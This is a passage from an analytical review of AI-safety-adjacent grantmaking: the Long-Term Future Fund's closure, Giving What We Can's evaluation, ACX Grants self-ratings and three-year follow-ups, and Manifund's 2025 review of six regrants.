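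Elsewhere in the thread, commenters discussed educational games, programmers' salaries, and whether the fund should drop effective altruism from its branding. By August 2026, nobody had reported in the thread that a game was finished.

Nicolae picked this grant because the recipient was a company rather than a person. It was one of 327 grants paid in its reporting period and made up less than 1 per cent of the money. It shows that the fund sometimes paid a substantial sum for a product that never appeared, and that the public learned of this only when an outsider looked into it. It doesn't show how often that happened, because a fund would have plenty of examples this bad whether half or nine-tenths of its grants failed.

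Nicolae claimed to have found numerous other cases, many of them worse, among digital creators, career changers and independent researchers, but gave no count. The team member asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. This would have been valuable because some of the apparent failures may have produced unpublished work, as Sempere had found with earlier grantees. One commenter wanted a fair sample instead. The commenter argued that research can fail to produce anything for good reasons, and that it is hard to predict what an audience will like, but that people paid to make videos or games should nearly always manage to make them.

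A fair sample does not need to be large. If a reviewer drew 30 of the 327 grants at random and found that half had failed, the failure rate for the whole period would probably be between about a third and two-thirds, which is a wide range but would rule out a rate of 90%.

Readers also discussed what a proper review would cost. Gooen thought a fund might reasonably spend 2 to 8 per cent of its budget on evaluation, though he doubted funders would like the idea. Another commenter calculated that 2 per cent of a $1 million annual budget is $60,000 over three years, enough to pay somebody competent for four to six months. One suggestion for a cheaper review was to email each grantee their original application, ask how far they had met its aims, and audit a random selection of the answers.

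Habryka wrote that he was "quite sad" about the lack of public retrospectives and would put them near the top of his list if he had more time. The team member said in the thread that, judging by progress reports, speculative advocacy projects like the game had rarely worked out, although the fund had not made many such grants. This self-evaluation gives no numbers, but it assesses a whole category of grants, including failures. Bergal's list of successes contains no comparable assessment.

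### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and recommends places to give it. In 2023 it began to evaluate the evaluators and grantmakers behind its recommendations, including the LTFF. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the researchers requested information from each organisation, identified the questions that would decide whether to rely on it, and investigated them until they could justify a decision. They averaged about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning and correspondence.

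They decided to recommend the LTFF, and gave three reasons:

- The fund attracted high-quality applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them.
- It could use a lot more money, which made extra donations more likely to be worthwhile.
- The researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks.

They also wanted the managers to answer applicants faster and to record their reasoning more often, more fully and to a higher standard. They attributed the slow replies and thin records mainly to the fund's difficulty in keeping up with its growing number of applications, which fits Bergal's account. The thin records would also make it harder to compare results with expectations later.

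All three reasons could be true of a fund whose grants had all failed, so the evaluation adds little evidence about what earlier grants achieved. It does support the view that the LTFF was a sensible place to donate in 2023, which is what Giving What We Can wanted to know.

Judging decisions has advantages when most grants are long shots. A competent manager who makes 20 grants, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, will have no successes about one time in eight. Someone who reads that manager's reasoning may recognise the competence long before it shows in the results. But careful reasoning can still rest on a wrong idea of what helps, such as a belief that a certain kind of research will matter. Ultimately, only outcomes can expose that kind of error, and a reviewer who shares the manager's assumptions is especially likely to miss it.

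Giving What We Can acknowledged that this was hard to judge. In the same round, it evaluated a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and found no good reason to prefer either fund. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, acknowledged that the research team lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Experts in the field often disagreed about whether a grant was good or bad, and it was hard to find out what effects each project had had. These difficulties apply at least as much to the LTFF, whose projects were often smaller and harder to understand without specialist knowledge.

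This outside review was not fully independent. Giving What We Can and EA Funds were both projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can also needed recipients for a catastrophic risks fund it was launching, and it decided to split that fund's budget equally between the LTFF and Longview.

In its 2025 round, Giving What We Can listed a new evaluation of the LTFF among its next priorities, because the last one dated from 2023. The fund closed before this could happen, so donors were still relying on the 2023 conclusion. In 2026, Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight candidates for evaluation, and only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

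### The closure and the promise of regular reports

EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. By its count, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The 23 grants that Sempere graded are less than 3 per cent of that number. More than half of all the grants, and about half of the money, date from the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024, after Bergal had stopped requiring detailed write-ups.

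Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund at the end, wrote in its closing announcement that it was stopping partly because other funders now made many similar grants and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. He also wrote that some of the most exciting grants had created the most legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and that he had begun to limit what he would consider as a result. Some projects the managers preferred may therefore have gone unfunded, which makes the grants from the fund's last years an imperfect test of their judgement.

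Parikh did not want a new team to inherit the fund's name. He thought its track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and that newcomers should have to earn their own reputation. This is a sensible warning to donors, and it also applies to the LTFF's own history. Most of the team that made the grants Sempere reviewed had left by 2023, and Bergal left that year. A success rate for all 820 grants would therefore average the judgement of several teams with different budgets and standards.

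A retrospective would still be useful after the LTFF's closure, because some of its managers planned to continue making grants and their old grants would help donors judge how well they pick projects. They planned to work through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. They kept control of about three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money, or $2.8 million, and planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought the fees were the lesser problem, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

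The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes the managers' willingness to hand over the money as a positive signal, but states that the 2023 evaluation does not apply to the new fund. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate that fund in early 2027, once there are enough grants to examine.

The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, which removes one of the main reasons the old managers gave for not reporting more. EA Funds promised quarterly reports that break grants down by cause and size, include some form of impact assessment, and explain a representative selection of decisions. Grants that must stay private will still count in the totals. If the impact assessments also cover them, outsiders will no longer have to guess how those grants performed.

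EA Funds asked readers to judge the new team by these reports and planned to publish the first before the end of 2026. The fund only launched in August, so its grants would be at most a few months old by then. The first report can show what the fund paid for and how quickly it answered applicants, but most projects will not have had time to succeed or fail. To assess their impact, EA Funds will have to follow up on the same grants in later reports, including those whose recipients have stopped responding.

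## ACX Grants: grantees' ratings of themselves and the follow-up three years later

Scott Alexander asked the first group of ACX grantees about their progress after about a year and again in 2025, so readers can check whether the early reports held up. Most of the projects, such as a deworming drug, lawsuits against factory farms and a campaign to change how Seattle votes, are not about AI, but people reporting to a funder probably face much the same temptations whatever they work on.

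### The ratings after one year

Scott Alexander announced the first round of ACX Grants in late 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, he had planned to spend $250,000, and outside donors added $1.3 million. He chose 38 projects from 656 applications. The awards ranged from $1,000 for a symbol to warn of harmful chemicals to $150,000 for a deworming drug.

In 2022 Alexander asked the grantees for a progress report and a rating from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* covers all 38 projects and two more that an outside donor funded. It lists ratings for 33 of these 40 projects, of which 24 were above 5, four were 5 and five were below 5. The most common rating was 8. Of the other seven grantees, four had asked Alexander to keep their progress private, and three described their progress but have no rating listed.

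Alexander reported an average rating of 6.5, which includes some private projects he did not fully list. The 33 published ratings average 6.7.

Grantees measured their progress against their own expectations, so their ratings are hard to compare. Nathan Young gave himself a 6 for a $5,000 forecasting project that he had put aside after winning much larger grants for other work. James Koppel gave himself a 5 after finding that his original plan for tutoring software probably wouldn't work. Nikos Bosse had built the forecasting wiki he had promised, and it had an active community, but his own work on it had stalled and he gave it a 4.

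### Why the average was above 5

Alexander suggested three explanations. Grantees might have underestimated their chances when they applied, they might be inflating their progress to look good, or things might really have gone better than expected.

It would be a little surprising if grantees had underestimated what they would achieve, since there were 17 applicants for every award and they had good reason to promise a lot. But they may have privately expected less than they promised. A funder could find out by asking each new grantee, once the award was certain, for the probability of reaching two or three milestones by set dates. If grantees reached many more milestones than they had predicted, either their forecasts were too low or they were lucky. Several rounds of data would help separate these explanations, because a habit of forecasting too low, unlike luck, should show up in every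 round.

The grantees may well have inflated their ratings, since they were sending them to Alexander, who had funded them, might fund them again, and was about to publish the ratings on a popular blog. To measure the inflation, he could have asked someone who hadn't seen the ratings to grade the full progress reports. He could also have had half the grantees send their ratings anonymously to a third party, then compared the two halves.

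Alexander's example of luck was the FTX Future Fund, which began giving away large sums just after his first round and gave several of his grantees much bigger grants. The published ratings allow a rough test of whether new money explains the high average. Eight of the rated grantees reported raising more money, from FTX or elsewhere, and they rated themselves a little over 8 on average. This group includes all three who gave themselves 10. The other 25 averaged 6.2, and 16 of them rated themselves above 5, so new money can explain only part of the high average. Even the difference between the two groups may owe little to luck, because donors prefer projects that are already going well.

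Some grantees may also have treated 7 out of 10 as an ordinary score despite the instructions, because they were used to marks and reviews that work that way. Alexander did not mention this possibility. A scale with words instead of numbers, such as "worse than I expected" and "much better than I expected", would have reduced this problem.

### How the ratings compare with 2025

In June 2025 Alexander published more updates from the first group and one-year updates from a second group of 33 funded in early 2024. He gave no numerical ratings this time, so it is impossible to tell whether the average rose or fell. But his comments and the grantees' reports show what became of the projects rated highest and lowest in 2022.

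| Project | 2022 rating | By June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software for checking drug-trial designs | 10 | Team built it, then moved to AI safety research |
| Deworming drug | 10 | Three mid-stage trials under way in Peru |
| Biosecurity centre at Stanford | 10 | Team thinks it went well but keeps the details private |
| Manifold, a prediction market | 9 | Large and well known, but short of revenue |
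| Making egg cells from ordinary cells | 9 | Partial laboratory progress, apparently turning to cattle |
| Climate policy in US states | 4 | Too few signatures for a Utah ballot in 2024 |
| Crowdfight, which matches scientists with helpers | 4 | Still running |
| Forecasting wiki | 4 | Still online, not very active |
| Screening for psychiatric drugs | 4 | Reported success in 2024, then stopped replying |
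| Study of how the brain represents precision | 1 | Abandoned, money returned |

None of the five projects with the lowest self-ratings had become a clear success, so those ratings were useful warnings. Nils Kraus, who gave himself 1, had received $40,000 for the brain study. In 2022 he had not started because his doctorate had taken too long, but he still intended to. He later found that the study needed more work than Alexander could realistically fund, and he gave the money back. Alexander appreciated his honesty.

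Manifold is the best example of a high rating that held up. Its founders received $20,000 and had raised $2.4 million by the time they rated themselves 9. In 2025 Alexander called it one of the programme's biggest successes and was also pleased with its offshoots, including Manifund, which now helps run ACX Grants. One founder wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that they would never have built Manifold without the grant competition. By this account, they decided to work together to enter it, had a first version ready on the day they heard they had won, and got their first few hundred users when Alexander linked to Manifold. Most of the credit seems to belong to the competition and the publicity rather than the money, since the founders built the first version before any money arrived.

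The ratings were much less informative in the middle of the scale. Six grantees had rated themselves 6. One of them, Growth Teams, later helped Rwanda's government develop a call-centre industry, which it says has contributed to 2,000 formal jobs. Another replicated eleven psychology papers. But an open-source vaccine project that received $100,000 from Alexander had mostly fizzled out, and an experimental science journal had closed.

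The ratings also left out some of the projects that Alexander later valued most. One was a lobbying project in Australia that became Good Ancestors, one of his favourites. Another was the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better federal science funding and which he thinks has "significantly improved science". His list of what grantees had already accomplished included three entries from the first round: Manifold (rated 9 in 2022), thousands of jobs in Rwanda and other countries (rated 6), and Seattle's new voting system (not rated).

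Even the agreement at the extremes is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alexander relied mainly on the grantees' own words in both 2022 and 2025. The comparison therefore partly measures how consistently grantees describe their projects, and someone who was cheerful about a project after one year may well still be cheerful after three.

### Grantees who changed their plans

The drug-trial project shows how hard it can be to grade a grant when the recipient changes plans. The statistician Michael Sklar received $100,000 to write software that would help the US drug regulator, the FDA, assess unusual trial designs faster. FTX added money, and by late 2022 two or three people were working on the project full-time. Sklar's team made its method roughly ten million times more efficient and showed it to American and European regulators, who encouraged the team to start by using it as a supplementary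 analysis. After OpenAI released GPT-4, the team concluded that powerful AI was closer than it had thought, renamed itself Confirm Labs and began studying how to attack language models and interpret their inner workings. Sklar and a colleague later did interpretability research at Anthropic.

The rating of 10 was reasonable in 2022 but a poor predictor of whether the FDA would get its software. Alexander wrote that he almost always approves of a move into AI safety, though he still wondered what the original project might have achieved. A reviewer of AI safety grants would probably overlook this grant because the application was about medicine. They would probably also overlook the $10,000 that Alexander gave to an anonymous political candidate, who lost the election and now works at an AI policy think tank.

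Troy Davis received $10,000 towards a campaign for approval voting in Seattle, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The campaign got its proposal onto the ballot. The city council then added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, in which people rank the candidates, and the rival narrowly won. Alexander found it confusing to evaluate whether this counted as a success. Later in the same post, he listed "Passed an instant runoff vote proposition in Seattle" among his grantees' accomplishments.

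A funder who accepts any worthwhile result, even if it isn't the promised one, will count more grants as successes. A reviewer could avoid this problem by recording separately whether the grantee delivered the original project and whether the grant produced something else of value.

### The grantees who sent no update

The 2022 updates include some kind of report for all 38 grantees from the first announcement. In 2025, grantees sent nothing for 13 of the 40 projects in the first group, compared with four of the 33 in the second group, whose grants were only a year old. Funders seem to lose touch with their grantees over time, which is unfortunate because later reports contain more information about results.

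Some grantees didn't reply for reasons unrelated to their projects. Many grantees told Alexander that his request had gone into their spam folders. He got no reply about a project on food supplies after global disasters, probably because the researcher had moved on, but a blog reader pointed out that it had produced a peer-reviewed paper. At least seven of the 17 projects he got no reply about had visibly made progress or were still active. He could find nothing about two others, which had received $1,500 and $1,000.

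Not responding to the three-year follow-up was still a slightly bad sign. The 11 non-respondents who had rated themselves in 2022 averaged 6.1, compared with 7.0 for the other 22 grantees who had rated themselves.

### The AI safety grants

ACX Grants is a poor sample of AI safety funding because Alexander tried to leave the subject to others. In 2021 he passed applications about AI to the Long-Term Future Fund. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), he says he mostly wanted to avoid AI alignment grants. Six AI safety projects still got money in the two rounds. They received $291,000, about a tenth of the total, not counting one grant whose size he did not publish.

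An anonymous doctoral student received $5,000 to help with travel and lost income while he applied for professorships. He rated his progress 8 after a top university offered him a job, and by 2025 he was leading AI safety research at what Alexander calls a good university. This is an excellent outcome for $5,000, but he might well have become a professor without the grant, because universities were already covering some of his travel and he was ready to start interviewing when he applied for it.

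An outside donor paid for Luca De Leo, who lives in Argentina, to get started in AI safety research. He rated himself 8 and was 90 per cent sure that applying was "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do". In 2025 Alexander had no update from him but knew that De Leo was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. De Leo then wrote in the comments that he didn't think he had ever received the request for an update.

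The group, now the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), has a couple of hundred members and is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* describes its staff in 2026 as 16 volunteers with limited hours. De Leo founded the group with Eitan Sprejer, so the credit is not all his. He believes the grant changed his life, and it may have, but BAISH's *Our Team* dates his involvement in AI safety to 2016, five years before the grant.

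**Good Ancestors.** In 2021 Alexander paid $90,000 for a year of work by Nathan Ashby, an Australian political operative, and admitted that he did not yet know what Ashby would do. Ashby helped found an institute that lobbied on catastrophic risks. After some difficulties and a change of leadership, it became Good Ancestors. Alexander gave its new head, Greg Sadler, $65,000 in 2024 and, as he announced on Astral Codex Ten, another $65,000 in 2025.

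Sadler's group reported in 2025 that it had testified on AI safety to an Australian Senate inquiry alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and was the only non-profit to do so in person. Alexander credited it with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. He estimated that his grantees had moved Australia's government from the 50th to the 60th percentile of how seriously it might take the most extreme risks from AI, and thought this work alone went "a substantial way" towards paying back the cost of the whole programme. He did not explain how he arrived at these figures. He classed the result as intermediate, because persuading a government matters only if its policies later prevent harm.

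In its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), Good Ancestors asked the Treasury in January 2025 for a national AI safety institute. In June, Alexander wrote that such an institute would significantly expand the field. Encouragingly, the government announced one in November. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release with Sadler as spokesperson, presents this as a response to calls from the country's AI safety community since 2023. It also says that the government was delivering on its own commitments, so Australia might have set up the institute without Good Ancestors, perhaps later.

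The best independent evidence is more modest. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Good Ancestors Policy among the Australian contributors to an international scientific report. This confirms that the government knows the group and considers it worth mentioning, but it doesn't show that the group changed any policy.

The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI, received $32,000 for a programme called Tarbell Voices and sent no update. Alexander saw from its website that the main fellowship had finished its first class of seven and was working on a second, but he couldn't find Tarbell Voices.

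Alexander reported that the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, on AI safety, "was completed successfully" and linked to a write-up. But the workshop already had its funding when he gave the organisers $40,000, which they had planned to spend on further research by participants that looked promising. The 2025 review does not mention any such research.

Apart Research, which helps new AI safety researchers get started, received $59,000. It sent no update, but it was publishing figures on its impact. According to Alexander, it seemed to urgently need more funding.

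All six recipients were still active in some form or had held the event they planned. De Leo, Tarbell and Apart had sent nothing, so counting silence as failure would have cut the success rate from six out of six to three out of six. Requiring evidence of the specific work in each application would also have made the rate much lower, because Tarbell and the workshop would not have qualified.

### The lessons Alexander drew

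In 2022 Alexander wasn't sure he had learned anything from the updates, because most projects had nothing decisive to report. By 2025 he had drawn several lessons, and the advocacy groups had impressed him most. He was wary of this, since lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians are good at making people feel heard. He had also talked to grantmakers who feared that an apparently excellent lobbying group they had funded was doing harm by taking attention away from better ones. The same caution ought to apply to his verdict on Good Ancestors, which rests largely on the group's own reports.

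Alexander was disappointed that people with obvious credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. Sempere had noticed something similar among LTFF grantees with a track record. A commenter objected that Alexander might be better at choosing among credentialled applicants. Suppose there are 100 applicants with credentials and 100 without, 20 in each group would succeed, and a funder picks ten from each. If six of the credentialled picks succeed and only three of the others do, the credentialled grantees will have succeeded twice as often, even though the two groups of applicants were equally promising. Alexander could still sensibly favour credentials in that case, but his reason would be that he is worse at judging applicants without them.

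Credentialled applicants may also find it easier to raise money elsewhere, which would reduce a grant's counterfactual impact. Alexander raised this worry about Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology that improves animal welfare. Its founder had worked at Google, and Open Philanthropy was already supporting it. The founder replied that about nine in ten traditional animal welfare donors wouldn't fund the group because it works with the farming industry. It might have found the money elsewhere, but a longer search would have taken time from its work.

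Alexander also came to value speed in grantees. The most successful ones tended to quickly succeed or at least get onto a promising track, and Manifold's founders sometimes finished a job before other teams had answered his email. A commenter warned that if applicants knew he was watching their response times, they would all start answering quickly and the signal would become useless.

Good writers also tended to be good grantees, a finding that Alexander, a writer himself, called "really self-serving". His method may exaggerate this, because he chose grantees from written applications and then judged most of them by written updates, which gave clear writers an advantage both times.

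Scott Alexander was least sure about the science grants. Many had led to published papers, but he couldn't tell whether the papers had changed anything. One grant funded a survey on whether the public accepts trials that deliberately infect volunteers. An adviser on that survey argued in the comments that nobody could feasibly work out how much it contributed to any later policy change, and that this difficulty is not evidence that it contributed little. The effects of much AI safety research are hard to measure for the same reason.

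When Alexander found an idea interesting but couldn't see how it would pay off, his doubt almost always proved correct. He funded those projects anyway, so this is a lesson about his own decisions rather than about how well grantees describe themselves. One reader suggested also asking rejected applicants how far they had got without the money. There were more than 600 of them in the first round alone, so even a modest response would have given Alexander something to compare his grantees with.

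### What the grants were worth

Alexander ended the 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten by asking whether the results justified the cost. He made a rough calculation as if he had been an early investor in the projects.

| Step | Alexander's figure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money spent | About $3 million | Leaves out the evaluators' unpaid time and the value of the publicity |
| Value of start-ups that began with a grant | About $50 million | Rests on old estimates for three companies |
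| Share an early investor might own | 5%, or $2.5 million | ACX Grants owned no shares, and later investors would have diluted them |
| Value of the charitable projects | $10 million | Assumes that they did as well as the start-ups |

The cost is the firmest number. The announced awards add up to $2.96 million, of which Kraus and one other grantee returned $65,000.

The $50 million is much less certain. Investors had valued Manifold at $22 million, and Highway Pharmaceuticals, which develops drugs for cats and eventually for people, at $5 million. Alexander described the third company, Valuebase, which estimates the value of land, as worth $14 million. Highway's founder pointed out that this was the amount Valuebase had raised, and guessed that it was worth three to five times as much. That would bring the total for the three companies to between $69 million and $97 million. Alexander's footnote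 allows a range of $50 million to $100 million. He used the bottom of the range because the valuations were old and Manifold had struggled to find revenue. At $100 million, the charitable projects would be "worth" $20 million instead of $10 million. If Manifold turned out to be worthless and the other two companies made up the remaining $28 million, the projects would be "worth" $5.6 million.

The 5 per cent is the share Alexander thought the earliest investors usually get. For Manifold, it would have meant valuing the company at $400,000 when it was a few weeks old. An investor's share shrinks when a company sells new shares to others. If each of these companies had sold a fifth of itself in each of two later rounds, the original 5 per cent would have fallen to 3.2 per cent, and the final figure from $10 million to $6.4 million.

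The last step of the calculation is the weakest. About a fifth of the grants went to projects that hoped to become valuable companies, so roughly $600,000 had turned into a notional $2.5 million, a little over four times as much. Alexander applied the same multiple to the other $2.4 million and got $10 million. This assumes that the charitable projects did as well as the commercial ones, but how well they did is what he wanted to find out. None of the three companies works on AI safety, so the calculation provides no evidence about the AI safety grants.

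Alexander knew the method was crude and called the result a sanity check. He thought the result might be too high, because one company accounted for much of the value, or too low, because he had chosen projects for the good they might do rather than their market value. The result also measures only the money's effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* mentions that several grantees found the recognition more helpful than the cash, so a funder without a famous blog could give the same people the same sums and get worse results.

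After the review, Alexander leaned towards running another round, though he didn't think the case for it was obvious. When he opened applications that summer, he said on Astral Codex Ten that he would try replacing some grants with agreements that give the programme a claim to shares if a project becomes a successful company. He also told applicants to expect a short follow-up form every few years. If the agreements work, ACX Grants will eventually be able to value a real stake instead of the imaginary 5 per cent, though only in grantees that become companies.

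## Manifund's 2025 review of six regrants

Regranting in AI safety goes back to the FTX Future Fund, which gave more than 100 people grantmaking budgets in 2022. That June, four months after launching, the Future Fund (2022) called regranting the model it was most excited about. Its regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and it thought these were about as good as its other grants. It would not otherwise have heard of most of them, and they took less than half as much staff time per dollar as its open call for applications. It would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of them (by dollars) without deferring to the regrantor. But eleven large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, so that figure is weak evidence about the small ones. Most projects had barely started, so the fund was judging proposals rather than results, and it marked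 several of its answers "too early to tell". It planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November.

Manifund began its regranting programme in 2023, after an anonymous donor who liked the Future Fund's version offered about $1.5 million. In April 2025 its newsletter, The Fox Says, published a review by Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined the staff. Richardson praised three regrants and picked three that seemed a poor fit for the programme.

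| Project | Regrants | Regrantors | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timaeus | $143,200 | 4 | Praised |
| ChinaTalk | $37,000 | 2 | Praised |
| Shallow review of AI safety, 2024 | $9,000 | 2 | Praised |
| Epoch AI | $200,000 | 1 | Poor fit |
| Center for AI Safety publication | $250,000 | 1 | Poor fit |
| SaferAI | $100,000 | 1 | Poor fit |

### What "poor fit" means

Richardson looked for new projects that needed money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss, and regrantors who knew something other funders didn't. These criteria tested whether regranting was the right way to fund each project, so a project could do excellent work and still get a poor mark if its backers could have paid for it in some other way.

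In an aside in the review, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen says that the three criticised grants weren't bad and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. But Chen explains that Manifund wanted its regrants to resemble early bets on undervalued people, and these looked more like top-ups for organisations whose quality other funders already recognised. Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, had earlier described a similar rule in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. Becker looked for grants that might go unfunded because they were too small or too political for other funders, or because the recipients were little known or didn't realise they should ask.

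This is a sensible test for a donor choosing whether to give to regrantors, to a fund such as the LTFF, or directly to an organisation. It is close to a test of counterfactual impact, since a grant that fills a gap is more likely to make a difference. It doesn't measure how much good the project did with the money.

### The three praised regrants

Timaeus studies developmental interpretability, which tries to understand a neural network by watching structure form inside it during training. The regrants it received in 2023 paid for a test of whether the approach was worth pursuing. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Timaeus founder Jesse Hoogland, gave the most, $100,000. Richardson considered this grant the ideal use of regranting, because a donor may know that Hubinger is an expert but not know which young researchers he has seen at work.

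The team later published numerous papers, held a conference, gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and raised $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had already applied to the fund when it posted its application on Manifund, and Richardson thought it would probably have received that money without the regrants. Hoogland agreed with Richardson that the regrants had saved the team months, and was "pretty sure" that public backing had also helped with later fundraising.

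Richardson also concluded that the test had succeeded and the approach was worth pursuing, but admitted to understanding it only shallowly. The applicants had written that they expected six months to be enough to confirm that the research programme was viable. In an earlier draft, *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), Richardson also cited the support of two established alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, was more cautious. In comments on *Adam Gleave*, a profile page at Manifund, Gleave was impressed by how well Timaeus had carried out its plans but had some background scepticism about this type of theory, because similar theories had explained little. Gleave still gave Timaeus $50,000, after disclosing an informal advisory role there and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices.

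Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) describes in more detail how Timaeus used Manifund money on a later project. The team asked for $670,000 to pursue four lines of research and received $80,680. It never started one of them and did not build the detector it had planned for another. The other two contributed to papers, some of them with other funders' support. By then Timaeus had merged into a larger organisation, Resolution. A reviewer could call this project a partial failure or a reasonable response to getting an eighth of the money, but the team published enough for readers to decide.

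ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, which Jordan Schneider had been running part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker and Hubinger gave it $37,000 over 2023 and 2024. Richardson praised its early coverage of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that surprised much of the West in January 2025. Richardson also thought the regrants had filled a gap philanthropists had left because China was politically awkward. According to Manifund, by 2026 ChinaTalk had five full-time staff and money from several funders, including Coefficient Giving.

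Richardson also reported that ChinaTalk's subscribers had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 since the first regrant. The application, Manifund's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, says the audience grew by 140 per cent in the year before the money arrived. At that rate, 26,000 subscribers would have become about 62,000 in a year, but ChinaTalk took more than a year and a half to reach 51,000. Growth usually slows as an audience gets larger, so the grant may still have helped, but the subscriber numbers are not evidence that it did.

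The application asked for $150,000, including $85,000 for a full-time fellow to write about AI in China with a focus on safety. The regrants were too small to pay for the fellow. Richardson recommended Becker's original case for the grant to readers. By then, Becker had added $5,000 and written that he had become "more bearish", though he still broadly stood by his reasoning. Richardson did not mention the change.

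The third praised project was Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of who was working on what in AI safety, an update of a well-received 2023 survey. Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd quickly gave $9,000, other donors gave $12,000, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. The survey came out in December 2024 and seemed about as comprehensive as its predecessor, but it got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy decided not to fund a planned glossy version for policymakers, so that version was never released, and the surplus went towards the 2025 edition. Richardson had hoped for a slightly better outcome but would have supported the grant even knowing the result.

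When Nanda funded part of the work, he wrote on Manifund that collections like this "add significant value", but by the time of the review he was less optimistic about this one than Richardson was. The review does not give his reasons, which would have been useful because he knows the field well.

This small grant has unusually good evidence for one of its claimed effects. On Manifund's page for *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Open Philanthropy thanks Chen for a forum post that brought the survey to its attention. This account comes from the second funder, not from a grantee with reason to flatter the first. But it explains only $5,000 of the funding, and Leech soon had to ask people to stop donating because a private donor had offered to cover the shortfall.

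### The three poor fits and how they stand in 2026

**Epoch AI.** Epoch researches trends in AI and builds benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. He argued that better measurements would help forecast advanced AI and persuade policymakers to prepare for it. The public proposal, Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, is only a few sentences long because Epoch didn't want anyone to copy the idea. Chen found the proposal sparser than Manifund would have liked but approved it.

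Richardson objected that such secrecy prevented other funders from learning about the project, that the sum was large for a single regrantor, and that Epoch already had major funders. Epoch AI's *Support us* supports the last point. It dates the regrant to January 2025 and lists two other donors who gave a total of $1 million for general support that month. Aschenbrenner had already addressed this objection, saying that none of Epoch's other funding was for this project. Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch and its funders thought less of the project.

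Another objection was that a new benchmark might speed up the technology it was meant to track, because AI companies can use good tests to train models as well as measure them. Richardson was troubled that OpenAI had commissioned Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of it. In a comment on Manifund, Kidd saw the same worry as a reason to fund Epoch, suggesting that money from Manifund's donors would make it less dependent on OpenAI.

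Chen had expected more public detail once the benchmark was released, and Aschenbrenner had hoped the full version would be ready by about the summer of 2025. As of December 2026, the grant's page had no results, and Epoch's donor list still called the project "Pilot for New Benchmark". Epoch has continued to raise money, including from Schmidt Sciences in December 2025 for another pilot, a set of open mathematical problems. An outsider can't tell whether the $200,000 produced a benchmark that Epoch published under another name, one it kept private, or nothing.

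Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to a platform for articles on AI safety that the center was starting. The platform launched in April 2025 as *AI Frontiers*, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. Richardson was impressed by the first articles and thought the grant was a reasonable use of money, but not a reasonable use of a regranting programme.

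Hendrycks disputed its inclusion because the publication was only a couple of weeks old. He suggested that Manifund look instead at his earlier grant for WMDP, a test of whether language models have knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. He said that grant was similar and that enough time had passed for its results to show. A year later, Manifund listed WMDP among its greatest successes and described it as the standard benchmark for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge.

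He was right that two weeks was too short to judge results. But Richardson objected to where the money came from, and good results could not answer that objection. If WMDP did have the same characteristics, Richardson's test would have counted against that grant too, even though it was one of the programme's best when judged by results. By December 2026, nobody had posted a progress report for *AI Frontiers* on the grant's Manifund page, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*. The proposal had set no target for readers or articles, so a reviewer would have to choose a standard as well as collect the evidence.

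**SaferAI** is a European non-profit that works on standards for managing AI risks and rates how well leading AI companies manage them. Gleave gave it $100,000 in February 2025, about a quarter of his total Manifund budget. Richardson worried that SaferAI was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle, so more money would help it less than it would help an organisation that lacked only money. Gleave had raised the same concern on Manifund when recommending the grant, but decided to go ahead.

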